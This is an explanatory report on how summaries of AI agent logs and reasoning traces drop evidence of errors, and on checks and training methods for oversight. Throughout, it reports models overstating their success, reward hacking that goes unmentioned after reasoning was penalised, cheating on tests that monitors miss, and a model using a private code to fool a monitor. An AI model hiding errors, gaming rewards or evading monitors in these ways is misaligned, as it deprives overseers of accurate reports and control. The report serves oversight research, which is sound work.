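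The evidence that agents do report may also be less reliable when something has gone wrong. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents built software in stages and tested their own work. When an agent's own tests passed, the stage still failed the researchers' hidden tests 28.7% of the time if the previous stage had succeeded, and 75.5% of the time if it had failed. The summary "all tests pass" can be accurate in both cases, but it is much weaker evidence that the stage works if the previous one failed.

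False claims in reports also tend to favour the agent. Yang and colleagues analysed 339 claims from cases where a user challenged a coding agent's report and the agent admitted a problem. Of these claims, 69.3% overstated the agent's success. This sample probably exaggerates the tendency, since users have less reason to challenge a report that is too modest.

The main opposing evidence comes from Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich. Reports on sessions that developers later had to correct left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions than other reports did. But the median session had 59 actions, so leaving out one more would raise the omitted share by 1.7 points. Although the difference looks reassuringly small, each of those reports could have left out one decisive step.

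A summariser instructed to list every failed check and deleted file could avoid this pattern. It could keep the evidence of most such errors while covering a tiny share of the log, so its r on faulty runs would be much higher than its average coverage.

### Why no percentage of fidelity is enough

People who commission summaries or surrogates can't rely on a simple rule such as requiring 95% fidelity. As the loan example showed, a surrogate with 95% fidelity might hide all of a model's errors or none of them. In the examples above, the share of evidence a page had to keep ranged from 13% to more than it could keep, even though the readers' skill stayed the same.

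A single figure also combines errors of different kinds. Xu gave monitors two runs of the same customer request that differed only in another customer's data. Monitors that compared just the requested item caught 99.7% of leaks in that item but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. When they compared everything, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of harmless replies. If nearly all leaks were in the requested item, the narrow comparison would have a high average score while missing almost every leak elsewhere.

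A more useful requirement would specify the kind of error and test summaries on runs that contain it. For example, a company could require summaries to mention a deleted test in at least 95% of the runs in which an agent deleted one. It might accept a much lower figure for formatting errors and should probably demand a higher one for leaked customer data.

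## Measuring what a summary has dropped

A company that requires its summaries to mention deleted tests needs a way to verify that they do. Looking for one known event is fairly easy, but measuring everything a summary has left out is much harder. Researchers use at least five kinds of check, and a summary can do well on one and badly on another because each measures something different.

| Check | Question it answers | What it can miss |
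|---|---|---|
| Content | How many of the source's facts does the summary keep? | Whether the lost facts were the important ones |
| Prediction | Can a reader predict what the model will do if the input changes? | Behaviour that the changed inputs do not trigger |
| Reconstruction | Can a second model rebuild the source from the text? | False statements and small but important details |
| Importance | Which steps did the answer depend on? | Steps that matter to the overseer but not to the answer |
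| Verdict | Do overseers catch as many errors with the summary as with the source? | Kinds of error that the test leaves out |

### Counting facts

The usual content check splits the source into atomic facts, the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own, and counts how many the summary supports:

coverage = (source facts that the summary supports) / (all source facts).

Many tests of factual accuracy work in the opposite direction, splitting up the summary instead. Schmidt and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, give the standard formula, which amounts to

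precision = (summary facts that the source supports) / (all summary facts).

Precision does not count omitted facts. Suppose a log contains ten relevant facts, and the summary correctly states three of them but omits that the agent deleted a failing test. Its precision is 100%, because everything it states is true, but its coverage is only 30%. Cutting the summary to one of those three facts would leave precision at 100% and lower coverage to 10%. Training a summariser for precision alone therefore does not reward it for including risky or awkward facts.

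Omissions can be far more common than false statements. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written summaries of patients' charts, in which clinicians found 46 omissions and five statements that the chart did not support.

Another content check is to write questions based on the source and have a reader answer them from the summary, as in the study of what coding agents leave unsaid. This tests whether the summary is detailed enough to use, but not whether an overseer would have thought to ask those questions.

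Most facts in a long record are unimportant, so someone has to decide which ones to count. To do this, Lin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions that doctors had summarized themselves. The model predicts which sentences from the notes a doctor would include in a summary. For a new admission, the method picks the 100 highest-scoring sentences, and a language model identifies which of them the AI's summary does not cover.

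Two clinicians reviewed the ten most important candidates from each of 25 admissions. At least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary. When a language model judged importance instead, the average was 3.3. The method costs 3 to 13 US cents per summary, so a hospital could afford to run it routinely.

However, it can find only the kinds of omission it learned to recognise from doctors' own summaries. A similar tool for coding agents might learn from engineers' old reports. One agent renamed its own chat account to impersonate a colleague, and few of those reports would describe an engineer doing that, so the tool might not detect its omission from a summary.

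Even when an evaluator knows which fact to look for, the summary may express it in different words. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, get around this by changing the source. One of their sources states that nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well. They change this to "two thirds" and measure how much less probable a language model now finds the same summary:

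Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′).

Here X is the original source, X′ is the altered one, S is the summary, and ℓ is the average log-probability of the summary's tokens. Δ should be large if the summary mentions the three quarters and small if it omits them.

The researchers tested this method on 80 pairs of summaries that differed only in whether they included a particular fact. Its score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen summary without the fact as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one with it, so guessing would score 0.5. With up to three alterations per fact, the method scored between 0.76 and 0.83, depending on the language model. The best of the other methods they tried scored 0.64.

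Part of this success came from wording, because rephrasing a fact without changing its meaning also changed the summary's probability. With one alteration per fact, correcting for this effect lowered the method's score from 0.71–0.78 to 0.59–0.62. The method also needs an evaluator to choose which facts to test, so it cannot find omissions the evaluator hasn't thought of.

The coverage score that Emmons and colleagues use for reasoning traces needs no list of facts. It finds gaps in an argument, but it compares the text with the answer, not with a source, so a summary could leave out an abandoned plan or a hint that influenced the model and still score 4 out of 4. A trace also gets full marks if it states that the model guessed a multiple-choice answer. The researchers warn that a model could exploit this by doing bad reasoning and then claiming to have guessed.

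### Predicting the model's behaviour

If an explanation conveys how a model reached its output, a reader should be able to predict what the model would do in a slightly different case. Researchers call this simulatability. To measure it, an evaluator shows readers an input and an explanation, changes the input, asks them to predict the new output, and then runs the model to see whether they were right. The score is

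gain = (accuracy with the explanation) − (accuracy without it).

Readers can often guess the output from the input alone, so the evaluator has to subtract the accuracy they reach that way. To find out what a summary has lost, the evaluator also needs a group that reads the full trace. Suppose readers predict 60% of outputs correctly from the input alone, 80% from the input and the trace, and 65% from the input and the summary. The trace adds 20 percentage points and the summary adds five, so summarising has removed three-quarters of the trace's benefit.

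A poor score does not always mean that information is missing. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) ran a reasoning model ten times on each question, and ten more times with each part of the question removed, to measure how often the model repeated its answer and which parts of the question the answer depended on. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 predicted both from a single trace less accurately than a small model trained for the task, which used less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated computing power.

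The small model did worse without the trace, so the trace contained useful information that the two stronger models had not extracted by reading it. If readers of a summary make poor predictions, the summariser may have dropped something, or the readers may have been unable to use it even in the original. An evaluator could separate these two causes by training one forecaster on traces and another on summaries. A gap in their accuracy would suggest that the summaries had lost information, though some of it might be information that no overseer could have read in the traces.

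Prediction checks also depend heavily on which input changes the evaluator tries. Suppose an agent deletes failing tests only when a deadline is close. If none of the changed inputs includes a deadline, readers could predict every output correctly from a summary that never mentions this behavior.

### Rebuilding the source

In a reconstruction check, a second model tries to rebuild the original from the summary. Anything it gets wrong may be missing from the summary. The model can also fill gaps by guessing. For example, a model asked to rebuild a coding log would probably include a successful test run whether or not the summary mentioned one.

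Recent work uses this idea to describe a model's activations in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. The first, a verbaliser, receives the activations from one point in a text and writes a description of them. A reconstructor then reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activations. Their score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE),

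FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h is the original set of activations, ĥ is the reconstruction, h̄ is the average over many texts, and E means the average over the cases tested. A reconstructor that always guessed h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Theirs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

These descriptions can contain information that a model never writes down. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, they helped its researchers identify cases in which the model seemed to suspect it was being tested but didn't say so. In another exercise, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and AI agents using the descriptions could discover that goal without seeing the model's training data.

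In the same work, paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly. Shortening them to two or three sentences lowered it substantially, as did rewriting them to remove contradictions. An editor who makes a description more coherent may therefore be discarding information about the model's internal state.

A good reconstruction does not show that a description is true. The Alignment Forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in which one autoencoder started its training with deliberately false descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one trained normally, although 99.3% of the first one's claims about the text were implausible. Even the normally trained one made plausible claims only 7.6% of the time.

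Both kinds of description usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may explain much of this. An autoencoder trained only on the part of each description about the last word still reached an FVE of 0.67. The post notes that Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 was much more accurate, despite a lower FVE of 0.61. In its descriptions, 64% of claims about themes and 24% of claims about details were plausible.

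*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether a reconstructor could distinguish true descriptions from false ones. The reconstructor preferred the right description to descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the false description differed in a single claim, it preferred the right one only 60.2% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing with 35 such cases. An overseer often has to make this second kind of distinction, for example between "the agent ran the tests" and "the agent skipped the tests" in otherwise identical accounts.

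Averages over a set of activations can easily hide one important feature. Suppose activations vary independently along ten dimensions. Nine concern topic and wording and have a variance of 10 each, while the tenth concerns whether the model is making something up and has a variance of 1. A description that captures the first nine perfectly but omits the tenth would score 1 − 1/91, or about 0.99.

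In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that early in training, the autoencoders' descriptions became better at revealing how a model had solved a mathematics problem. The descriptions then got worse at this while reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that training may replace information useful to an auditor with information that helps the reconstructor more.

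They therefore tested descriptions on auditing tasks directly. In one task, a model saw 30 questions with the right option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. If the model got the last question wrong, a judge had to use the description to decide whether the mark had caused the mistake. Scores on this task stopped improving after the first fifth of training. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study in which such descriptions were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour.

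### Finding the steps that mattered

An importance check is meant to identify the steps a summary should keep. The simplest version is to remove a step from a trace, let the model continue, and check whether its answer changes. But a model can often recover the missing content from later steps, so the answer may stay the same even if the step originally mattered.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure importance without removing anything. They stop a trace just before a step and have the model finish it 50 times, then do the same just after the step. The step's importance, which they call its advantage, is

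A(s, a) = P(same answer | s, a) − P(same answer | s),

where s is the prompt and everything written before the step, a is the step itself, and "same answer" means the one the original trace reached.

In one solution to a geometry problem, two steps looked almost alike. In both, the model suggested that it might have made an error and should check its setup. One step had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, but the other uncovered a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

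Steps like that are rare. In traces by the small model Qwen3-1.7B, only about 2% of steps changed the chance of the final answer by more than ten percentage points. Du and colleagues asked other language models to act as judges and find these steps by reading the traces. They scored each judge on the share of important steps it found and the share of its picks that were important. The best judge without special training reached about a ninth of the highest score that measurement noise allowed. Models trained for the task reached about half of that maximum when the trace ended in a wrong answer, but only 10% to 20% when the answer was right.

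A summariser told to keep the key steps will therefore probably choose many wrong ones, at least in correct solutions. The experiment used small models and mostly mathematics, so the result may not apply fully to leading models. People seem to have a similar problem. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people could identify which steps influenced later ones, and found that models did not use their steps as human readers would expect.

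A step with no advantage may still be necessary. Suppose a model has to decide whether two statements are both true, and it always evaluates each one correctly. The step that evaluates the first statement has zero advantage, because the model would have written something equivalent anyway. But a summary without that step would be missing part of the argument.

A step's importance to the answer also differs from its importance to an overseer. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories about personal disputes and asked whether each story's author was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one step that mattered to the answer. When the prompt hinted at the answer, this fell to 15%, which suggests that the hint often settled the answer before any reasoning began. A summary that kept only the steps that mattered to the answer would usually be empty in those cases.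 It would even omit a sentence in which the model admitted using the hint, which an overseer would want to read more than any other.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* instead tests how much a trace helps a weaker model. The researchers took traces that ended in correct answers, gave small models increasingly long opening portions of each, and had them finish the problem from there. Their main measure, first-order transfer utility, is the small models' average accuracy across these lengths. If accuracy is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% after each successive quarter of a trace, transfer utility is 50%. If accuracy stays at 20% until the last quarter and then jumps to 80%, transfer utility is 35%.

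According to the paper's abstract, the traces of the best-performing models ranked lowest, but the detailed results are more mixed. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 models, came tenth for transfer utility, while Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy, came first and third. The correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was only −0.35. Transfer utility correlated more strongly with trace length (0.68), so longer traces tended to help the small models more. This is some reason to worry about condensed reasoning, although the rankings were still fairly similar after correcting for length.

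Transfer utility also predicted how well a weak monitor, Phi-3-mini, could check mathematics. When a model's traces had higher transfer utility, the errors that the monitor flagged in that model's work were more often real. For graduate-level science questions, this relationship disappeared or reversed after the researchers accounted for length, probably because the monitor lacked the necessary knowledge.

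An evaluator could apply the same measure to summaries by giving them to the small models in place of partial traces. The evaluator would first have to remove the answer from each summary, because a summary that only stated the correct answer would get an almost perfect score. Even then, the measure would show how well a summary helps a reader solve a problem, not how well it helps an overseer notice that a solution is wrong.

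### Comparing overseers' verdicts

A verdict check is the most direct measure of what an overseer needs. The evaluator randomly assigns overseers to read either the source or the summary, gives both groups the same cases, instructions and time limit, then compares how many errors each group catches and how many false alarms it raises. This is a practical version of the legal test for whether a summary of classified evidence leaves a defendant nearly as well off as the evidence itself would. No overseer should see the same case in both forms, because an error found in one would be easy to spot in the other.

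An invented example shows why a content score cannot replace this check. An evaluator has logs from 100 faulty runs and 100 sound ones. Each faulty run's log contains 20 relevant facts, and exactly one of them reveals the error.

| | Full logs | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| All facts kept, faulty runs | 2,000 of 2,000 (100%) | 1,800 of 2,000 (90%) |
| Facts kept that reveal an error | 100 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
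| Share of those that overseers notice | 60% | 75% |
| Errors caught | 60 | 30 |
| False alarms on sound runs | 10 | 10 |

The summaries keep 90% of the facts, but overseers who read them catch only half as many errors. The 90% is high because most of the facts have nothing to do with the errors, and the summaries lose only 140 of those 1,900. They keep only 40% of the facts that reveal errors, and this figure gives a much better warning. It slightly overstates the loss, because overseers notice more of what remains in a shorter text (the r × a model again, with r = 0.40 and a = 0.75).

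Verdict checks need many judgements. A study would need about 40 judgements of faulty runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 30% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% would take about 385 in each group, even if every judgement were independent. The study of web-browsing agents that found no difference between two interfaces had only 24 wrong answers for each, so it could easily have missed a difference of that size.

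Monitors make larger studies affordable. OpenAI's suite for measuring monitorability has 13 evaluations in 24 environments, and compares monitors that see a model's reasoning with monitors that see only its actions and outputs. The evaluations are of three types:

- Intervention evaluations change something in the model's environment, such as adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell why the model's behaviour changed. They resemble prediction checks, but the monitor has to explain a change instead of predicting one.
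- Process evaluations use problems with only a few valid solutions. Experts list these in advance, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took. This is close to a content check.
- Outcome-property evaluations are verdict checks. The monitor has to predict something measurable about the output, such as whether the model's code cheats on its tests.

OpenAI reports scores as "g-mean²", which ordinarily means the share of bad cases caught multiplied by the share of good cases passed. In the invented example, the score would be 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54 for the logs and 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27 for the summaries. A monitor that flagged everything or nothing would score 0.

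The suite could directly test what summaries lose if it included monitors that see only the summary, and OpenAI has the raw traces needed to run this test. One of OpenAI's early results suggests the loss could be considerable. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions about their behaviour, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy". Monitors improved more when they could read the reasoning behind the reply than when they saw only the reply. OpenAI concluded that the models were not forthcoming with users.

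The suite also shows why one overall score is not enough. Most of the models OpenAI tested were fairly easy to monitor, but monitors did very badly on an evaluation of sycophancy, in which a model adjusts its answer to please the user. That evaluation is named after Scruples, the collection of dispute stories that Du and colleagues used. They found that a hint can settle the answer before the reasoning starts, which may help explain the low score, although they tested a much smaller model.

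### Planted and natural errors

Evaluators can test overseers with errors that models made or with errors that the evaluators planted. They know the number and location of the planted errors, but they can count only the natural errors that somebody has already found, which may leave out the hardest to find. Planted errors should go into the source before the summariser processes it. Otherwise the test would miss cases in which the summariser drops an error, plays it down or silently corrects it.

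*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* uses both planted and natural errors, and the results for one kind may not hold for the other. To plant an error, a larger model secretly inserted a wrong answer partway through a trace and carried it through to the conclusion in confident language. The natural errors came from problems that most of the tested models got wrong. The table gives Phi-3-mini's average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of faulty traces it caught with the share of its flags that were right.

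| Task | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 0.851 | 0.759 |
| Law school admission questions | 0.346 | 0.726 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.270 | 0.231 |

Scores were higher for planted errors than for natural ones in mathematics but much lower on the law school questions, so no single correction would convert one score into the other. The gap also varied between models, as the earlier comparison of QwQ-32B with GPT-OSS-120B showed. Some of these differences may have other causes, since the problems with natural errors were harder and F1 depends on the proportion of faulty traces.

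Planted errors are likely to differ from real ones. A planted error often conflicts with the sound reasoning around it, whereas a model that misreads a question may build a consistent solution to the wrong problem. Evaluators also plant only errors they can imagine. Many real failures leave little to find, as when an agent never opens the file that contains the defect.

A planted-error test can mislead when natural errors are harder to find than planted ones. Suppose an evaluator plants 50 errors in a set of logs, and overseers find 40 of them along with 12 natural errors. If natural errors are just as easy to find, the overseers have caught 80% of them, so there were about 15 in total and three remain. If overseers catch only 40% of natural errors, there were about 30 and 18 remain. The test results are the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the evaluator would need experts to examine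 a random sample of the logs in full, and even experts may miss some errors.

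## Keeping explanations readable without hiding errors

When tests of overseers reveal that an explanation hides errors, developers can train the model to reason in a way that is easier to check, or leave the model as it is and change how they present its traces and logs. Training is riskier, because rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good can teach it to describe bad work as if nothing were wrong.

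### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Prover–verifier games are an early form of such training. A strong model, the prover, solves problems whose answers the developers know, and a weaker model, the verifier, judges whether each solution is right. A "helpful" prover earns a reward when the verifier accepts its correct solutions, and a "sneaky" one when the verifier accepts its wrong solutions. The verifier trains on solutions from both, so it should gradually stop accepting those that merely sound convincing. Developers hope that people will also find the helpful prover's solutions easier to check.

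Rewarding a model only for correct solutions that a verifier accepts can reduce its accuracy. Suppose, as an invented example, that a compact method is right 90% of the time, but the verifier can follow only half of the correct solutions. A longer method is right 80% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct solutions. The compact method earns a reward in 0.90 × 0.50 = 45% of cases and the longer one in 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%. Training therefore favours the longer method, and accuracy falls by ten percentage points. Someone who acts only on answers that pass a check is still better off with the longer method, but someone who never checks is worse off.

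### A penalty that reached the reasoning

A seemingly simpler approach is to penalise bad reasoning wherever it appears in a trace. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task.

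Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that did not contribute to any production model, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the model's reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

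If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. A monitor that searched the traces for suspicious words would therefore have reported an improvement even though hacking had increased.

In a comparable run after Google removed this visibility of the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty had caused the model to stop mentioning it. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

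Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, similarly warn that penalising particular content pushes models to hide bad intentions instead of abandoning them. They note that Google calls Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, although the new model's reasoning is still legible. A developer that tracked only legibility could miss such a decline in monitorability.

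### Flawed rewards and silent cheating

Leaving a model's reasoning trace alone during training does not guarantee that the trace will be honest. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models with rewards that contradicted their instructions but were not based on their reasoning. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the training rewarded answers that exceeded it. In another, models compared two equally good responses but received a higher reward for favouring Gemini's. In the third, they received a reward for code that passed some of its tests but not all.

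The models hacked in 87% of cases on average, and a monitor that read their traces flagged only 18% of the hacks. Some answers were three times the word limit, even though the reasoning before them was mostly about staying within it. The models discussed the prompt's instructions but had learned in training to do something else.

Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to state in the prompt what the reward actually favours. They give a language model examples that earned high and low rewards, and have it generate descriptions of what the reward favours. They keep the description that most helps an untrained model to score well, then add it to the prompts during training. The models' traces became much more candid, with lines such as "We need to produce buggy solution". Monitorability scores rose by an average of 24 or 42 points out of 100, depending on the measure. The method doesn't require anyone to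 know beforehand how the model will cheat, but the reward is still wrong, so the method exposes cheating without removing the incentive for it.

### Rewarding informative traces

Anwar and colleagues, whose bound limits how much a trace can tell an overseer, also designed a reward for traces that are informative about the output. The model makes 16 attempts at the same prompt x. For an attempt with trace z and output o, the reward is based on

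Î = log π(o | z, x) − log [ (1/16) Σ π(o | z_k, x) ],

where π is the probability the model assigns to the output, and the sum runs over the traces z_k from all 16 attempts. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1 on average across the 16 traces, Î is log 8, or about 2.1 nats. If the output is equally likely after any of the traces, Î is zero. The researchers divide Î by the output's length, rescale it and cap it so that it does not overwhelm the reward for doing the task.

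One of their tasks shows why this might discourage deception. Models solved hard mathematics problems, but the grader also accepted any negative number. If a model writes an honest-looking derivation and then answers "−1", the trace earns almost no reward, because that answer would be about as likely after any other honest-looking derivation. Admitting the trick would make the trace informative, but the models also earned a reward when a monitor saw no sign of cheating. The easiest way to earn both rewards is to solve the problem honestly and write an honest trace.

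The researchers tested the reward on this task, on Python problems with incomplete tests, and on translating mathematical statements into the formal language Lean. They used models with seven billion parameters.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Cheated | Correct | Coverage, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Task score | 96% | 3% | 0.8 |
| Python | Task score and monitor's approval | 72% | 25% | 1.7 |
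| Python | Both, plus informative traces | 12% | 71% | 2.6 |
| Mathematics | Task score | 99% | 1% | 2.1 |
| Mathematics | Task score and monitor's approval | 97% | 1% | 3.3 |
| Mathematics | Both, plus informative traces | 1% | 19% | 3.3 |
| Lean | Task score | 85% | 14% | 1.0 |
| Lean | Task score and monitor's approval | 98% | 1% | 1.0 |
| Lean | Both, plus informative traces | 26% | 23% | 2.5 |

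Legibility scores were above 3.9 out of 4 in all nine cases, so they could not be used to detect the cheating. Coverage scores were more useful for Python and Lean but not for mathematics, where models that cheated 97% of the time scored about as well as models that almost never cheated.

Rewarding the monitor's approval cut the monitor's accuracy to 28% for Python, 6% for mathematics and 1% for Lean. Adding the reward for informative traces brought accuracy back up to 89%, 94% and 51%. But cheating had also become less common, so a monitor that always answered "no cheating" would have scored about 88%, 99% and 74%. The clearest benefit is that the models cheated less. It is harder to tell how well the monitor could spot the cheating that remained.

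The method is somewhat less accurate than training on a flawless task score, which gave 78% correct answers for Python, 24% for mathematics and 34% for Lean. But developers would need such a reward when they don't have a flawless score. The strength of the reward also needs careful tuning. When the researchers set it too high, a smaller model collapsed into very simple traces and often failed to produce working code.

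A model could try to earn the reward by copying its answer into its trace. To test this, the researchers trained the larger GPT-OSS-120B on science questions and, in some runs, told it that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. In those runs, 55% of its traces contained the answer at least twice, compared with 4% under a standard prompt. But the estimated reward rose only slightly, and a judge found deliberate gaming in about 1% of cases.

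A more serious weakness is that Î measures how informative the trace is to the model that wrote it, not to an overseer. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a small model for solving equations while making a monitor expect it to fail, then added the reward for informative traces. In one of five runs, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor. In three, it wrote more of its working but sometimes included mistakes that it ignored when calculating the answer. In the last, it reasoned in a private code. That run had by far the highest Î, although the model could no longer solve the equations reliably. Anwar and colleagues suggest calculating Î with the monitor's probabilities instead, which should prevent a code that the monitor can't read from raising Î, but they did not test this.

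### Traces that teach models and traces that people like

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's long traces were the best material for training smaller models, but that people rated them the least interpretable. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, gives details of training four models to answer questions about events that happened at the same time. R1's traces led to the highest accuracy in three of the four. Summaries of those traces and explanations written afterwards led to lower accuracy, and short, correct, program-generated traces were among the worst.

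Each of 100 people then rated one kind of trace on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement or question | R1's traces | Summaries of them | Program's correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.84 |
| There were no major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.72 |
| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.31 |

The middle row should worry anyone who designs summaries for overseers. A language model wrote the summaries from R1's traces in under 100 words each, so they are very unlikely to have had fewer missing steps than the traces. People seem to have judged completeness by how smoothly the text read.

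Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should choose training traces separately from the explanations they show users. This makes sense for oversight too, as long as the original trace is kept for monitors and auditors. Making the model itself reason more briefly is riskier. In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave models misleading hints and found that methods for compressing their reasoning made them more likely to follow a hint without admitting it. Longer explanations made such cases easier for a monitor to catch. It is therefore safer to shorten the trace after the model has written it, and to give readers access to the original.

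### Linking summaries to their sources

A summary that links each claim to the passage behind it lets a reader check a doubtful claim in seconds. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who returns in the morning to find that an agent has run 46 experiments and written 166 reports. The agent had also narrowed six model families to two and chosen a scoring threshold that discarded partly correct answers. A summary of the findings might omit both decisions, though either could change the conclusions.

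Their system, Atlas, shows such a run as a tree of decisions, including the directions the agent postponed or ruled out, and links each decision to the work it produced. In a study, 14 researchers each reviewed one run with Atlas and another with an ordinary chat workspace, with the full transcript available in both. They said Atlas made the agent's decisions clearer and reviewing much less demanding. These self-reports warrant some caution, since the redesigned interface for checking web agents seemed to raise people's confidence without helping them catch more wrong answers.

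*ReasoningLens* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that divides a long trace into blocks and labels each by what it does, such as breaking down the problem, checking a result or abandoning an approach. A reader can open any block to see the steps inside. The best of five language models labelled about 80% of blocks correctly, so a reader who opened only the blocks labelled as checks could miss checks that had been given another label.

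ReasoningLens also highlights possible errors. In a test on 130 traces with planted errors, the best model found 97% of safety problems and 88% of needless repetition, but only 48% of logical errors. An overseer who relied on the highlights would miss about half of the mistakes most likely to make an argument wrong. Highlights could still save time if the reader treats unmarked blocks as unchecked rather than sound.

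A more basic limitation of links is that a reader can follow them only from claims in the summary. The agent that deleted a failing test could have linked all 16 tests it listed to the right lines of code, and the reader would still not have known about the deletion. Links from the log back to the summary would help. The interface could shade every part of the log that the summary refers to, leaving the deletion unshaded. But most of a typical log would also be unshaded, so the interface would need to rank the unshaded parts.

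### Quotations, failed checks and doubts

Quoting the evidence word for word makes distortion harder. If the agent that reported "All clean" had been required to quote the line supporting its claim, a reader could have noticed that the line contained no results. A simple program can also check that every quotation appears in the log, but it can't detect whether the agent chose a misleading one.

Some evidence suggests that monitors benefit from a similar requirement. In 2025, Yang and colleagues trained a monitor to give evidence for its verdicts, and it struck the best balance between missed cases and false alarms for six of eight kinds of misleading hint. Training may explain part of the gain. Simply demanding quotations can make a monitor too strict, as happened with the jury of models that accepted almost nothing once it had to quote code for each condition of a security flaw.

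Failed checks, deleted files and skipped steps should come at the top of a summary. Ordinary software can compile most of this list from the log, so it need not depend on the agent's judgement or honesty. The list may be short. The study that compared coding agents' reports with their logs found only about one hard-to-undo command for every five sessions. Failed tests are more common, because programmers and agents routinely run tests that fail until the work is finished. The summary should probably list only the failed tests that did not later pass, along with any test that the agent changed or removed.

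The order matters because a confident conclusion can affect how people and monitors read everything after it, as the false answer keys did in the physics study. A list of exceptions directs attention to the places where something may be wrong, much as the warning about unusual apartments did in the price experiments.

Summaries should also keep any doubts expressed in the source. When an agent can't find a youth ticket price and estimates it, adding "estimated, not found on the website" to the figure takes only six words and shows the reader what to look up. A summariser could follow the rule that no claim may sound more certain than the passage it comes from. The rule can't help when the agent was wrongly confident, and it becomes less useful if a model hedges everything, because readers will stop noticing the hedges.

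### Asking a second model what is missing

A second model can compare the log with the summary and list what the summary left out. The tool that looked for omissions in summaries of patients' charts works in much the same way, and clinicians confirmed just over half of its top candidates. Such a model can therefore find real omissions, but many of its suggestions will waste the reader's time.

In the earlier illustrative example, a one-page summary kept the evidence of 70% of errors, and readers caught 56% of all errors. If a critic restored half of the missing evidence, the page would contain evidence of 85% of errors, and readers who still noticed 80% of it would catch 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%. But the critic's list would also make the page longer, and if readers then noticed less than about 66% of the evidence, they would catch fewer errors than before.

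The wording of the critic's question also matters. Asking "Is this summary complete?" tends to produce a yes, so it is better to ask "What in this log would make someone reject the work?", which requires the critic to look for evidence. The critic should probably answer before it reads the agent's summary, so that the agent's conclusion doesn't influence it, and then compare its answer with the summary. A critic built on the same model as the agent may miss the same mistakes.

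### Reading some runs in full

Every method so far depends on software or a model to choose what the overseer sees. Reading a random sample of runs in full does not. If an overseer reads 10% of runs and notices 90% of the errors in them, the chance of catching an error that occurs once is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. If the same error recurs in 20 runs, and the readings are independent, the chance of catching it at least once is

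1 − (1 − 0.09)^20 = 1 − 0.91^20 ≈ 0.85.

Reading runs at random is a good way to find habits, such as an agent often deleting failing tests, but it would miss a single disaster 91% of the time. An organisation that fears one leak of customer data therefore needs a check that covers every run.

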